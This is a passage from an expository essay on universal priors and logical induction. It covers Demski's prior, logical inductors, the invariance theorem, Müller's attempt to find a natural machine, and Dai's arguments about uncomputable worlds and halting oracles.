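The accepted sentences form a growing theory. Each undecided sentence has some fixed chance of being drawn each time, so the theory eventually implies either that sentence or its negation. The prior probability of a sentence is the probability that the resulting complete theory contains it.

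To illustrate the procedure, let Z be "every symbol is 0" and S be "there is a second region", and suppose that the only sentences are Z, S and their negations. If "not" adds one bit to a sentence's length, the first draw selects Z and S with probability 1/3 each and their negations with probability 1/6 each. With probability 1/2, the first draw is Z or "not Z", and the second draw then selects S rather than "not S" with probability 2/3. This adds 1/3 to the 1/3 probability that S is drawn first, so the probability of a second region is 2/3.

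In a full language the draws never end, but any sentence consistent with the starting axioms might be drawn first. Its probability is therefore at least proportional to 2^(−length), however improbable its content seems. Suppose the observations follow some program and the starting axioms include those of arithmetic. A sentence only slightly longer than the program is enough to state that the observations follow it. Together with the axioms, that sentence implies each symbol in turn. As with M, this limits how many times the prior can give the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less.

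A program can approximate Demski's prior by running the procedure and searching for contradictions as it goes. It may have to throw out a sentence long after accepting it, so the estimates can rise and fall before they settle.

Demski, Benja Fallenstein and the writer of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* later changed the procedure to draw Turing machines instead of single sentences. Each machine prints a list of sentences, possibly an endless one, which makes the sampling more like Solomonoff's. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that the modified prior doesn't predict as well as Solomonoff's, but the proof is only a sketch, with an acknowledged gap. Observations that follow a program should cause no difficulty, for the reason just given, so any weakness presumably concerns observations that involve chance.

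### Prices in a market for sentences

Logical induction is another way to assign probabilities to sentences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50% on day n, anyone can buy or sell shares in it that day for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a separate process keeps proving theorems from a set of axioms.

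The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time). It exploits the reasoner if it risks only a limited amount but its possible profits grow without limit. To check this, we value the trader's shares in each world that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out.

*Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper by the same group, constructs an algorithm that meets this standard and proves that its prices converge. The limiting prices, written P∞(φ) for each sentence φ, form a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories. If they didn't, a trader could make a guaranteed profit. For example, if the prices of "A" and "not A" converged to a total of 90 cents, a trader could buy one share of each every day and be sure of making 10 cents each time.

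Traders also prevent the price of a consistent sentence from falling to zero. Suppose that the axioms never refute φ but its price keeps falling. A trader can buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The total cost never reaches $1. But if the price went to zero, the trader would end up with unlimited shares, each worth $1 in worlds that no theorem ever rules out. The price must therefore stop somewhere above zero. By combining such traders for all sentences, one gets a floor for each:

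P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−K(φ))

where C is a positive constant and K(φ) is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence φ. The description whose length matters here is a description of the sentence and not of a world.

The limit P∞ also dominates M. If each observation is represented by a sentence, "the nth symbol is 1", that the axioms do not constrain, then P∞ gives every finite string x at least a fixed fraction of M(x). Its regret therefore has the same bound as M's, plus a constant number of bits.

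However, M doesn't dominate P∞. An observation sequence can mark each sentence of arithmetic in turn as true or false, so that the marks are consistent but not necessarily correct. No program fed with coin flips has a positive chance of printing such a sequence, so M gives this property probability zero. P∞ gives it a positive probability because it can be expressed in a single consistent sentence.

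On any particular day, the reasoner has only the prices it has computed in a finite calculation. There is no general way to tell how close these are to their limit, P∞. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the theory mainly for the period before the limit, when a reasoner has to judge statements that it can't yet prove or refute. They show, for example, that logical inductors learn to predict theorems before the deductive process proves them.

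### Exceptions that nobody could find

If the axioms are consistent and include those of arithmetic, neither Demski's prior nor the limit of a logical inductor meets Gaifman's condition. Every proof can be encoded as a number, and for each number n, a short calculation shows that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction from the axioms. So each statement "n does not encode a contradiction" is a theorem, and any finite collection of these statements has probability 1. Under Gaifman's condition, "no number encodes a contradiction" would also have probability 1. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms can't prove this general statement, so its negation is consistent with them. Both priors therefore give the negation a positive probability and the general statement a probability less than 1.

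The leftover probability goes to theories that are wrong about numbers. According to these theories, some number encodes a contradiction, but it isn't 0, 1, 2 or any other number that one could write down. Such theories have models, which contain extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers, so no search for contradictions will eliminate them.

Theories like these can also affect ordinary generalisations. Consider the hypothesis that a ball is white if its number encodes a contradiction and black otherwise. It predicts a black ball at every draw, but it is consistent with there being a white ball somewhere. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.3 to "every ball is black" and 0.1 to theories with a white ball that nobody can ever draw. As black balls accumulate, the probability of the generalisation rises towards a limit of 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

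In this example, the probability that the next m balls are all black still tends to 1 for any m, so predictions are unaffected. The difficulty is in becoming certain of the law itself. For instance, one could watch a program run for any length of time without becoming practically certain that it never stops, unless there happened to be a proof.

Carnap's m*, by contrast, meets Gaifman's condition, because Carnap defined the probabilities of laws as limits, but it gives "everything is F" probability zero. In a language with arithmetic, no prior has all the advantages.

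| Prior | Meets Gaifman's condition? | Sentences with positive probability | Can a program approximate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnap's m*, infinitely many individuals | yes | not "everything is F" | yes |
| Hutter and colleagues' | yes | all that are true in some separating world | no |
| Demski's | no | all that are consistent with the axioms | yes |
| Limit of a logical inductor | no | all that are consistent with the axioms | yes |

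In a language that contains arithmetic, a prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition must give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, and no program can approximate such a prior. Carnap's language avoids this problem only because it contains no arithmetic. For a reasoner who has to calculate, giving up the condition seems the smaller loss, because the false theories it would rule out make no difference to any particular prediction in the long run.

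### What a sentence can say

In Gaifman and Snir's setting, sentences express no more than sets of output strings do, because one can encode each world as an infinite binary sequence, and every sentence then corresponds to a set of sequences. Some sets correspond to no sentence, since there are only countably many sentences. Sentences can express more when the strings leave out part of the world. Observation sequences, for example, leave out the second region, but "There is a second region" can be stated in any language with a word for regions.

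A sentence can also describe a world incompletely, whereas a program must either fix every symbol of its output or leave the choice to coin flips with definite probabilities. For example, "Every raven is black" doesn't specify the number of ravens or the colour of swans. Its weight goes to a whole class of theories, and further sentences determine those details.

This changes the probability of short statements that are hard to satisfy. One example, from an earlier section, is the statement that the first million symbols are the earliest string of that length that no shorter program can print. M gives this a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000). If a program of 1,000 bits can print the statement, a logical inductor gives it a probability of at least C × 2^(−1000). The two priors disagree less than this about any one string, because the axioms of arithmetic can't settle which string qualifies.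 Different complete theories pick out different strings, and most of the probability may belong to theories that pick the wrong one. A high probability for a sentence therefore doesn't guarantee a high probability for the property it really expresses.

The choice of words matters even more for unobserved parts of the world. In the example of Demski's procedure, the probability of a second region was 2/3 because the language had a short sentence for it and denying it took an extra bit. If the language instead had a short sentence for "there is only one region" and expressed the existence of a second region by adding "not", the same procedure would give the second region a probability of 1/3, and no observation could correct either figure.

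## How far the answer depends on the description language

The probability of a second region changed when the language had a short sentence for a different claim. Programs raise the same difficulty, because somebody has to choose the universal machine that runs them. The usual reassurance is the invariance theorem, which limits how much the results from two universal machines can differ. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found it independently in the 1960s, and Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam’s Razor*, quotes Kolmogorov as calling it the basic discovery of the theory.

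### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal machines, and let t be the translating prefix that makes U imitate V. If t is c bits long, then for every object x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

To prove this, take the shortest program p that prints x on V. If U reads t and then p, it also prints x, and this input is K_V(x) + c bits long, so U's shortest program for x is at most that long. The prefix t doesn't depend on x, so the same c works for every object. Exchanging the two machines gives another constant, c′, for the opposite direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than the larger of c and c′.

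The same step works for weights. Every description p on V has a counterpart on U, namely t followed by p, which weighs 2^−c times as much. Adding up over all the descriptions whose objects have property A gives

W_U(A) ≥ 2^(−c) × W_V(A)

Changing the machine can therefore reduce the weight of a property by at most a factor of 2^c. This also holds for properties that nobody can observe, since the proof concerns only programs.

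Suppose that c is 100. The weight of a property can then differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. That sounds hopeless, but evidence multiplies too. An observation provides one bit of evidence against a hypothesis if it is half as probable under that hypothesis as under a rival, and 100 bits of contrary evidence cancel the whole factor. If one hypothesis predicts every symbol with certainty and the other treats the symbols as tosses of a fair coin, a hundred symbols are enough. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time takes longer. Each toss of the biased coin gives about 0.03 bits on average, so 100 bits take roughly 3,400 tosses. (The odds between two rivals can shift by as much as c + c′ bits, because a new machine may favour one of them and count against the other.)

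The theorem does not guarantee that c is small, however. Sterkenburg points out that the order of the choices matters. If one fixes two machines and compares them on longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero. But if one fixes a sequence first and then chooses two machines, the complexities they assign to it can differ by any amount.

### A one-bit description for any world

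Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how easy it is to find a universal machine that gives a particular string a high probability. Let s be the record of a million tosses of a fair coin. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000). Now build a second machine that reads the first bit of its input. If the bit is 0, the machine prints s and stops. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the input as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is universal, because it can run any ordinary program with a 1 in front, and it gives s a probability of more than one half.

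One can rig a machine in the same way for any world that has a program, by replacing the instruction to print s with that program. The translating constants are very unequal. The rigged machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one, because the imitation program must contain s. In the theory, as Müller puts it, "all the universal computers are created equal", though most people would call the rigged machine unnatural.

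This rigging has little lasting effect on predictions. Suppose the favoured world produces s as its first million observations. The first observation that departs from s eliminates description 0. Every other description has half its ordinary weight, so the remaining descriptions have the same relative weights as on the ordinary machine, and the two machines make the same predictions from then on. A machine that favoured many false worlds would take longer to match the ordinary one.

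### What evidence can correct

In the toy language, some changes of code are harmless and others have a permanent effect. Its descriptions were 0 for endless zeros, 10 for alternating symbols, 110 for three zeros followed by ones, and 111 for endless zeros in a world with a second region that no observation reaches. The table compares the original code with one that exchanges 0 and 110 and another that exchanges 0 and 111.

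| | Original code | 0 and 110 exchanged | 0 and 111 exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth symbol is 0, after 000 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Fifth symbol is 0, after 0000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second region, before any evidence | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Second region, after endless zeros | 1/5 | 1/2 | 4/5 |

Exchanging 0 and 110 greatly changes the prediction of the fourth symbol, but once that symbol arrives, all later predictions agree. Exchanging 0 and 111 changes no predictions, because the two worlds produce the same symbols and their combined weight is 5/8 under either code. No observation can therefore correct the difference in how the codes divide that weight between the two worlds. Two people using these codes could make identical bets on every symbol forever, while one was 20% confident that there was a second region and the other 80%.

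For predictions under full universal priors, the convergence theorem does the work of the fourth symbol. If a computable source generates the observations, each prior's predictions approach the true probabilities with probability 1, so they approach each other's. Sterkenburg originally took this agreement to follow from the invariance theorem alone, but his later chapter corrects this. The theorem keeps the ratio between the two priors within fixed limits, and a ratio can rise and fall within limits for ever. Each change in the ratio is a symbol on which the two predictions differ. (Computable approximations to two universal priors may fail to converge even when a computable source generates the data.)

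No such theorem exists for a property that no observation can test. Swapping 0 and 111 multiplies the odds on a second region by 7 before any evidence. Once a fourth zero has ruled out the other two worlds, the factor is 16, and no further evidence can change it.

### Whether a longer theory can be less probable when it predicts the same things

People disagree about whether 1/5 and 4/5 are probabilities of anything. Vladimir Slepnev's *The Strong Occam's Razor* summarises a debate about this on the forum LessWrong. Its main example is a pair of theories, "physics as we know it" and "Odin created physics as we know it", which make the same predictions because Odin never interferes. The strong razor is the claim that the shorter theory is still more likely to be true.

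One participant defended the claim by the rule that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. "Physics, and Odin created it" requires everything that "physics" requires and something more, so it must be less probable. Slepnev objected that this assumes one theory can be true and another false even when they make the same predictions. Even granting that assumption, the argument has a gap. The rival to "physics with Odin" is "physics without Odin", which is also a conjunction, and the rule doesn't rank one conjunction against the other. In the toy language, "endless zeros" is at least as probable as "endless zeros and a second region", whichever code one uses, but the second region can still have a probability of 4/5.

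Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, answered that the ordinary concept of truth plainly distinguishes the two theories, so a formal definition that can't distinguish them is defective. Slepnev then tried to draw out the intuition with a thought experiment. You can seal a person in a box where they will suffer for fifty years, and send the box away so fast that no evidence from it can ever reach you. A rival to ordinary physics, in which the victim harmlessly vanishes when you close the lid, predicts everything you will ever see equally well. If you still refuse to close the lid, Slepnev suggested, you already believe that the theory without the exception is more likely.

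He admitted that the argument infers what is true from what people ought to do. It also doesn't prove the strong razor, because even someone who thought the victim had only a 20% chance of still being in the box would refuse. The refusal suggests that people treat facts that no one can observe as real and important, but it doesn't show whether they should favour the shorter theory about those facts.

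The opposite view is that only whole classes of theories with the same predictions have probabilities. This is the natural reading of Solomonoff's prior, which assigns probabilities to observation sequences. Descriptions 0 and 111 then describe one sequence with a probability of 5/8, and exchanging their codes leaves that probability unchanged. This view is plainly right about some examples in the debate. Classical mechanics has a Hamiltonian and a Lagrangian formulation, and mathematicians can define the real numbers by either cuts in the rational numbers or binary expansions. No possible world makes one formulation of mechanics true and the other false, so it makes no sense to ask which is more probable.

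The second region is different because 0 and 111 describe different worlds. One commenter proposed counting theories as equivalent only if they predict the same observations for every possible observer, anywhere. By this test the two worlds differ if anyone could live in the second region. Another commenter mocked the stricter view that unobservable worlds are neither real nor unreal. People in a parallel universe can observe it, so whether there is a fact about its existence would depend on whether those people exist, and by the same view there is no fact about that for us. The class view therefore avoids the arbitrary choice of code, but gives no answer to questions that seem to have one.

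One can also keep the weights but interpret them differently. Finney, applying UDASSA, wrote in the same discussion that we exist in the output of every program that produces our experiences, including the one with Odin, so it is meaningless to ask which of them our universe is really running. But far more of our weight is in the shorter programs, so Finney would bet against Odin. Slepnev went further and dropped talk of truth and belief altogether. In his view, if you are asked whether an unreachable region of space contains galaxies or unicorns, you should answer "galaxies" because that answer gives a higher total reward when the rewards from all programs are added up by weight. You also shouldn't close the box, because the victim suffers in the programs with more weight.

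If the weights only express how much someone cares about each world, two people with different codes no longer disagree about a fact. That makes the arbitrary choice of code easier to accept, but it also removes any reason to tell somebody with an odd code that he is wrong. If his language had a short description for the vanishing victim, he could close the lid with a clear conscience, and the theory would give no grounds for objecting except that his preferences are unusual.

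A preference for short theories can also be a matter of convenience. One commenter recalled that some theories of the aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light, match the predictions of special relativity exactly. But they assume absolute space and time, and anyone who started from that assumption would have struggled to discover general relativity. Another pointed out that electromagnetic potentials carried over to quantum mechanics much better than electromagnetic fields did. On this view, the shorter of two equivalent theories is the better one to work with. Slepnev asked what would happen to this reason once physicists had discovered all the laws. It would no longer apply, since there would be no further theory to find.

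### A creator or a simulation

Dai raised the same issue in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. He asked what the theory implies about whether we live in a universe without a creator, and about the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. He also asked whether complexity is objective, given that any definition of it depends on a free choice of machine.

If the objects are observation sequences, the theory gives no answer to either question. A program for a world with a creator and a program for one without may print the same observations, and Solomonoff's M adds their weights.

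If the objects are worlds, an answer exists but depends on the description language. Suppose that the laws of physics take 16,000 bits to describe and that a creator who leaves no traces takes 50 more. The world with the creator is then 2^50 times less probable than the same world without one. On a machine whose simplest instruction sets up a mind that chooses some laws, including the creator could take no extra bits and leaving it out could take 50. A commenter on Dai's list remarked that every language has some bias of this sort. He thought that English favours explanations that involve minds and that Turing machines favour worlds made of discrete cells. Somebody would also have to decide which programs contain a creator, which is the same problem that defeated Schmidhuber's marking function.

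The probability that we live in a simulation also depends on locators. A program's weight doesn't depend on how long it runs, so a world with very simple laws might, after an enormous time, contain a computer that simulates our physics. If that world's laws took 200 bits and ours took 16,000, a simulated observer could have a locator 15,800 bits longer than an unsimulated observer's and still be as probable. But the locator has to single out our simulation among all those the world ever contains. If these include every kind of physics, the locator must in effect specify our laws, and the total description is no shorter, as with the program that runs all worlds. A simulation would be more probable only if simple worlds tended to simulate physics like ours, and nobody can currently know whether they do.

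### The search for a natural machine

Anyone who thinks that unobservable properties have real probabilities needs a reason to prefer one language. Sterkenburg quotes Solomonoff's late admission that he had long felt the dependence on the machine to be "a serious flaw in the concept" and had tried to find an objective device. Solomonoff eventually accepted the choice of machine as a subjective part of a person's prior information. Carnap had moved the same way, from the single measure m* to a family of measures with a parameter that the user sets.

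It is reasonable to choose a language that reflects what one already knows, as long as one doesn't count that knowledge twice. A scientist who designs a language that gives known physics a short description can't also treat the success of known physics as new evidence for it. Knowledge of the observed part of the world also doesn't settle whether 0 or 111 should have the shorter code.

Müller tried to weight machines by how often random input leads to them. He started from the lopsided constants in the rigged example, which suggest that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. After a universal machine reads one bit, it processes the rest of its input as some other machine would, so random input bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. Müller restricts the walk to universal machines, so if only one of the two possible bits leads to another universal machine, the walk takes that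 bit. The walk leaves the rigged machine at once and is very unlikely to return, because returning takes about a million particular bits. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights for averaging the machines' priors.

He proved that it doesn't settle down. Consider a series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. Every machine in the series is universal, since a run of zeros leads to one that can do everything. But the chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on, so the chance of never leaving is

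(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29

A walk that enters the series may therefore never come back, and the fraction of time it spends at any particular machine tends to zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

A second proof better explains why the attempt failed. If any computable rule that relabels strings one for one is applied to the output of every universal machine, the result is the same collection of machines, with the same chances of moving between them. Natural weights for the machines would therefore give a string the same probability as every string into which some rule can turn it. Since there are infinitely many such strings, each would have to have probability zero. Indifference over infinitely many worlds has the same problem, which arises here for languages.

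Smaller collections of machines do have the long-run shares that Müller wanted. In one of his examples, each machine turns into a fixed universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its input. But someone has to choose the string and the fixed machine. Relabelling all the outputs also gives another collection that works just as well but moves the probabilities to different strings. A commenter on Dai's list later suggested measuring the distance between languages by the length of the interpreter from one to the other. Another recognised the idea as a random walk and wondered whether it would converge. Müller's result suggests that it would not, at least if the walk included every universal language.

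Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because somebody always has to decide which string stands for which object. For example, one can describe the state of a gas by listing the positions of the particles first or their velocities first, and the two encodings differ by a relabelling. Exchanging 0 and 111 is also a relabelling, of worlds instead of gas states. Müller's conclusion is a theorem only for his own method, and for other methods it is an argument. Excluding some relabellings as too complicated would require a measure of complexity, and so a machine. This holds even for the relabelling that swaps a million random bits for a single 0, which certainly looks complicated. Restricting the choice to "simple" machines, such as those with the fewest internal states, is circular for the same reason.

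In practice, people imagine something like an ordinary programming language and hope that any reasonable machine can imitate any other with a short translating prefix. This is probably good enough for prediction, because a lifetime of observations contains far more bits than the prefix. It is not good enough for the second region, where a ten-bit difference between two reasonable languages permanently changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. If an agent chooses what to observe, a bad choice of machine may even keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct that choice.

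### Whether the prior justifies Occam's razor

The dependence on language also weakens a popular argument for preferring simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg finds it in the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who claim an "objective and absolute" version of Occam's maxim. The argument is that predictors based on a universal machine favour data with short descriptions, and they converge to the truth in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth.

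Sterkenburg replies by restating both premises. Wood and colleagues proved that the priors from universal machines are exactly the mixtures of all lower semicomputable hypotheses, with weights that are also lower semicomputable. So the first premise means only that these predictors assume a source that some program can at least approximate. "Essentially every case" in the second premise means every case in which that assumption is true. The conclusion is then that predictors that assume such a source succeed when there is one. Domination gives the same guarantee for any list of hypotheses with positive weights, even a deliberately convoluted one.

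Even if the weights favour short descriptions, which sequences have short descriptions depends on the machine. Any finite sequence is simple on some machine, as Müller's rigged machine showed. Sterkenburg adds that even the link between length and weight depends on how the priors are presented, because feeding universal machines with tosses of a biased coin generates the same class of priors. If the coin lands 1 nine times in ten, the input 1111 arrives with probability 0.66 and the input 0 with probability 0.1, so the longer string has the greater weight. The resulting priors are no worse at prediction, so it is hard to attribute their success to a preference for short programs.

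Another defence, which goes back to Solomonoff, is that the prior is a gold standard. Nobody can compute it, but better methods might come closer to it, much as real reasoners can approximate ideal norms of rationality. Sterkenburg answers that this standard gives too little guidance, because every computable method of prediction approximates the prior of some universal machine under some limit on computing time. Anyone who recommends approximating a particular prior must therefore justify the choice of machine, and the convergence theorem can't justify it because the theorem applies equally to all universal machines.

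The most concrete support for simplicity comes from machine learning. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who set the parameters of neural networks at random and looked at which functions the networks computed. Functions with short descriptions under a common data-compression method came up far more often than others. Mingard and colleagues suggest that such networks may generalise well partly because this bias matches the structure of real data, and they see a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but rejects the comparison. He thinks the finding shows that the networks have one particular bias, which suits some kinds of data, and that researchers still have to find out which kinds.

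Sterkenburg's criticism does not undermine a modest version of Occam's razor, since any prior over infinitely many descriptions must give low probabilities to nearly all the long ones. But a prior can satisfy that requirement and still favour billion-bit descriptions over ten-bit ones. To rule that out, one needs a reason to think that the world is simple in a particular language.

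## Worlds that no description in the language captures

The choice of description language affects the probabilities only of worlds that have a description. A world that no program can generate has probability zero on every universal machine, and no evidence can raise that probability. Dai has argued since 2005 that every formal language leaves out some worlds, including some that a sensible person wouldn't rule out.

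### A halting oracle for sale

A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines, for every program, whether it ever stops. No program can do this. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code, then runs forever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "runs forever". The first program would therefore be wrong about the second, whichever result it gave.

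Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined that aliens contact Earth and claim that some laws of physics are not computable. They sell sealed black boxes that they say are halting oracles, able to answer one question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. Many people want to buy a box, but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud refuses to allow it. Its programmers gave it UDASSA, in which every world comes from a program, so it gives halting oracles a probability of zero and attributes the sample's perfect record to chance. Dai argues that people would instead doubt the aliens at first and change their minds after enough correct answers.

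The prior could be based on a stronger machine with a built-in halting oracle, but the same problem would arise for that machine. A program for the stronger machine can print all the box's answers, so the aliens' claim gets a positive probability. By the same argument as before, though, no program for this machine can compute which of the machine's own programs stop. If the aliens offered a box that could, the new prior would give their claim a probability of zero. A still stronger machine would have the same problem with its own programs.

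### Definitions instead of programs

Dai had earlier proposed skipping these levels by using definitions in the language of set theory, which can express nearly all of mathematics. If the language has n symbols, a definition of length l adds n^(−l) to the weight of the object it defines. A definition doesn't have to give a way to compute the object. "The sequence whose kth digit is 1 if the kth program stops, and 0 otherwise" defines a halting oracle's answers, so they have positive weight, as do the answers of the oracles for stronger machines, which can also be defined.

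He then found a device that even this measure leaves out, one that decides whether any given sentence of set theory is true. The reason is a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which implies that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. To see why, number all the sentences of the language, and suppose that a formula True(n) holds exactly when sentence n is true. A language that includes arithmetic can describe operations on its own formulas, such as inserting a formula's number into the formula itself. With such operations one can construct a sentence G, with number g, for which

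G if and only if not True(g)

If G is true, True(g) holds, so G is false. If G is false, True(g) doesn't hold, so G is true. So no formula can do what True was supposed to do.

A definition of the device's answers would provide such a formula, namely "the device answers yes to sentence n". The device therefore has no definition in set theory, and its weight is zero. A richer language could define this device, but not one that answers questions about the richer language's own truths. Dai considered such a device very unlikely but not impossible. He didn't know whether induction can't be formalised, whether nobody had found the right formalism yet, or whether the intuition was wrong.

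### An object with too little probability

Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, gave another argument, which doesn't mention devices. Berry's paradox concerns phrases like "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in under twenty words", which seems to define that very number in under twenty words. Dai takes any prior P over a list of objects and considers the first object whose probability under P is below 1/n, where n is a gigantic number with a very short name. This is a short description of the object, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give the object a reasonable probability, but by definition P gives it less than 1/n.

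This version has a gap. One can't specify the object without specifying P, so the description isn't short if P is complicated enough, as a commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* pointed out. Demski also questioned whether length should be the only thing that determines probability, and asked whether Dai could derive the paradox from domination alone.

Dai replied with a version that does this. It is easier to follow with milder thresholds than his. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let xₙ be the first object with P(xₙ) below 2^(−2^n). There always is one, because only finitely many objects can have a probability above any given positive number. Now define a rival prior:

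Q(x) = ½ P(x) + Σ 3^(−n), summed over every n for which xₙ = x

The terms 3^(−n) add up to one half, so Q adds up to 1 if P does.

| n | P(xₙ) is below | Q(xₙ) is at least | Q exceeds P by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1/256 | 1/27 | 9 |
| 5 | 1/4,294,967,296 | 1/243 | 17 million |
| 6 | about 5 × 10^−20 | 1/729 | 2.5 × 10^16 |

For example, if P gives each whole number k the probability 2^−k, then x₅ is 33, which has a probability of about one in 8.6 billion under P and at least one in 243 under Q. The ratio of Q's probability to P's grows without limit, so P doesn't dominate Q, although Q dominates P because Q is always at least half as large as P.

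The argument doesn't contradict the theorem that a universal prior dominates every lower semicomputable prior. If P is universal in that sense, Q isn't lower semicomputable. To find xₙ, one would have to know that an object's probability stays below the threshold, and an approximation from below can never confirm that. A prior can thus be universal only within some class, and Q is then outside the class. (If P is computable, so is Q, which leads to a conclusion much like Putnam's about computable measures.)

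Demski suspected that "the first object with P below the threshold" was ill-defined, because it seemed to refer to every level of language at once. Dai answered that the phrase is well defined for any well-defined P and requires a language at most one level above the one that defines P. Generalising about all well-defined priors together might cause problems. Demski agreed that there was still an easy way to defeat any particular candidate prior.

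But the lack of a best prior is not obviously a defect, any more than the lack of a largest number is. The argument matters only if we have some reason to expect xₙ to turn up more often than P predicts. A commenter on the 2012 list objected that the phrase isn't a description in Solomonoff's sense, since nobody can use it to compute the object. Dai replied that we can't rule out some uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device to find the object and present it to us. The Berry argument therefore relies on the same possibility as the story about the aliens.

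### Whether the prior has to include the true world

Yudkowsky replied to Dai that Solomonoff's prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, and doesn't assume that the universe is computable. When people reason about uncomputable physics, their reasoning is presumably still a computation, so their predictions are in the mixture. By the regret bound, M's total loss can exceed theirs by only a fixed number of bits. Others have added that an observer receives only finitely many answers from the box and M gives every finite record a positive probability, so a good record can still count in the box's favour.

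This defence is stronger than Dai's story suggests, because M gives the box's record a much higher probability than chance would. Suppose the scientists ask about a million programs in a fixed order. A short program can print all the correct answers if it contains the number of them that stop. It runs all million in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. The number takes 20 bits. If the instructions take another 200, a million correct answers have a probability of at least 2^−220 under M, compared with 2^(−1,000,000) if the box were tossing coins. M therefore gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less at most 220 times in the million. An intelligence that used M to predict the answers would have a good reason to let people buy the boxes.

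A real machine could only approximate M, and no computer can work out all the box's answers in advance. But the machine could learn to expect that later checks won't contradict the answers. Under a simple computable rule, if the box's answer is that a program never halts, the program will still be running whenever anyone checks it.

M still gives probability zero to the claim that the box is right about every program, because the extra number grows as the list of programs gets longer and no single program prints the whole endless series of answers. Carnap's measure also gave probability zero to laws about infinitely many individuals, and Yudkowsky's defence is essentially Carnap's, that only the next instance matters. Part of the case for M over Carnap's measure is that M can become confident of general laws, though only computable ones. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's defence has to give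 up that part of the case.

The defence has two further difficulties. Demski noted that some uncomputable priors dominate Solomonoff's, so doing as well as every computable competitor doesn't single out Solomonoff's prior. Dai pointed out that the competitors might not stay computable. If the aliens' boxes are genuine, a person who owns one can use it to reason, and might then outperform M.

### Sequences and bets that defeat the prior

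Dai also argued that a computable competitor could outperform M. An adversary with a halting oracle can work out, at every step, which symbol M gives the higher probability, and then supply the other. An agent that always guesses M's more probable symbol is then wrong every time. The trivial strategy "always guess 0" is right whenever M gives 1 the higher probability. This must happen infinitely often, because otherwise the sequence would eventually be all 1s and M would still give 0 the higher probability. The trivial strategy's lead therefore grows without limit.

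Yudkowsky objected to counting right and wrong guesses. M does much better when it is scored by the probabilities it assigns. On this sequence it never gives the actual symbol a probability above one half, so it never does better than someone who always assigns one half. But the regret bound limits M's total extra loss relative to that person, so the probability M gives the actual symbol must approach one half. Yudkowsky also thought it unfair to test a predictor against an opponent who knows what it will predict. This objection seems right about M, since an adversary who can calculate any predictor's guesses in advance can make all of them wrong.

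Dai then considered bets whose odds nobody can compute. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number that any program of n bits prints before stopping, and it grows faster than any computable function. Suppose you think the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). You can decide to bet without knowing either number. So a computable reasoner can use an uncomputable probability, as long as it can prove which option has the higher expected payoff.

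Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case, without a superintelligent adversary. Dai offered a game in which the symbols are BB(1) ones, then a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, and so on. In each round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 always pays 2^−100. The runs soon become far longer than 2^100 rounds, so a player who knows the rule can prove that always betting on 1 is better than waiting for the zero. M has no hypothesis that captures the rule. After each run, it gives a zero too much probability at positions with short descriptions, such as twice the length of the previous run. An agent that used M would bet on 0 at those positions and lose 2^−100 each time. This would happen in every run, so its total loss would have no limit.

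The loss is tiny relative to the time it takes. Roughly speaking, fewer than 2^100 positions in a run have descriptions short enough to mislead the agent, so it loses less than 1 per run, and the runs are longer than any computable function of their number. Dai anticipated this complaint and proposed shorter runs. Each length would be the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe given the earlier lengths, so it would exceed the previous one by at most about 2^101. This sequence of lengths is also uncomputable, so something in the world would have to produce it. The games therefore show that M can lead to bad bets in an uncomputable world, but they don't make such a world more likely.

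### Whether anyone can conceive of the device

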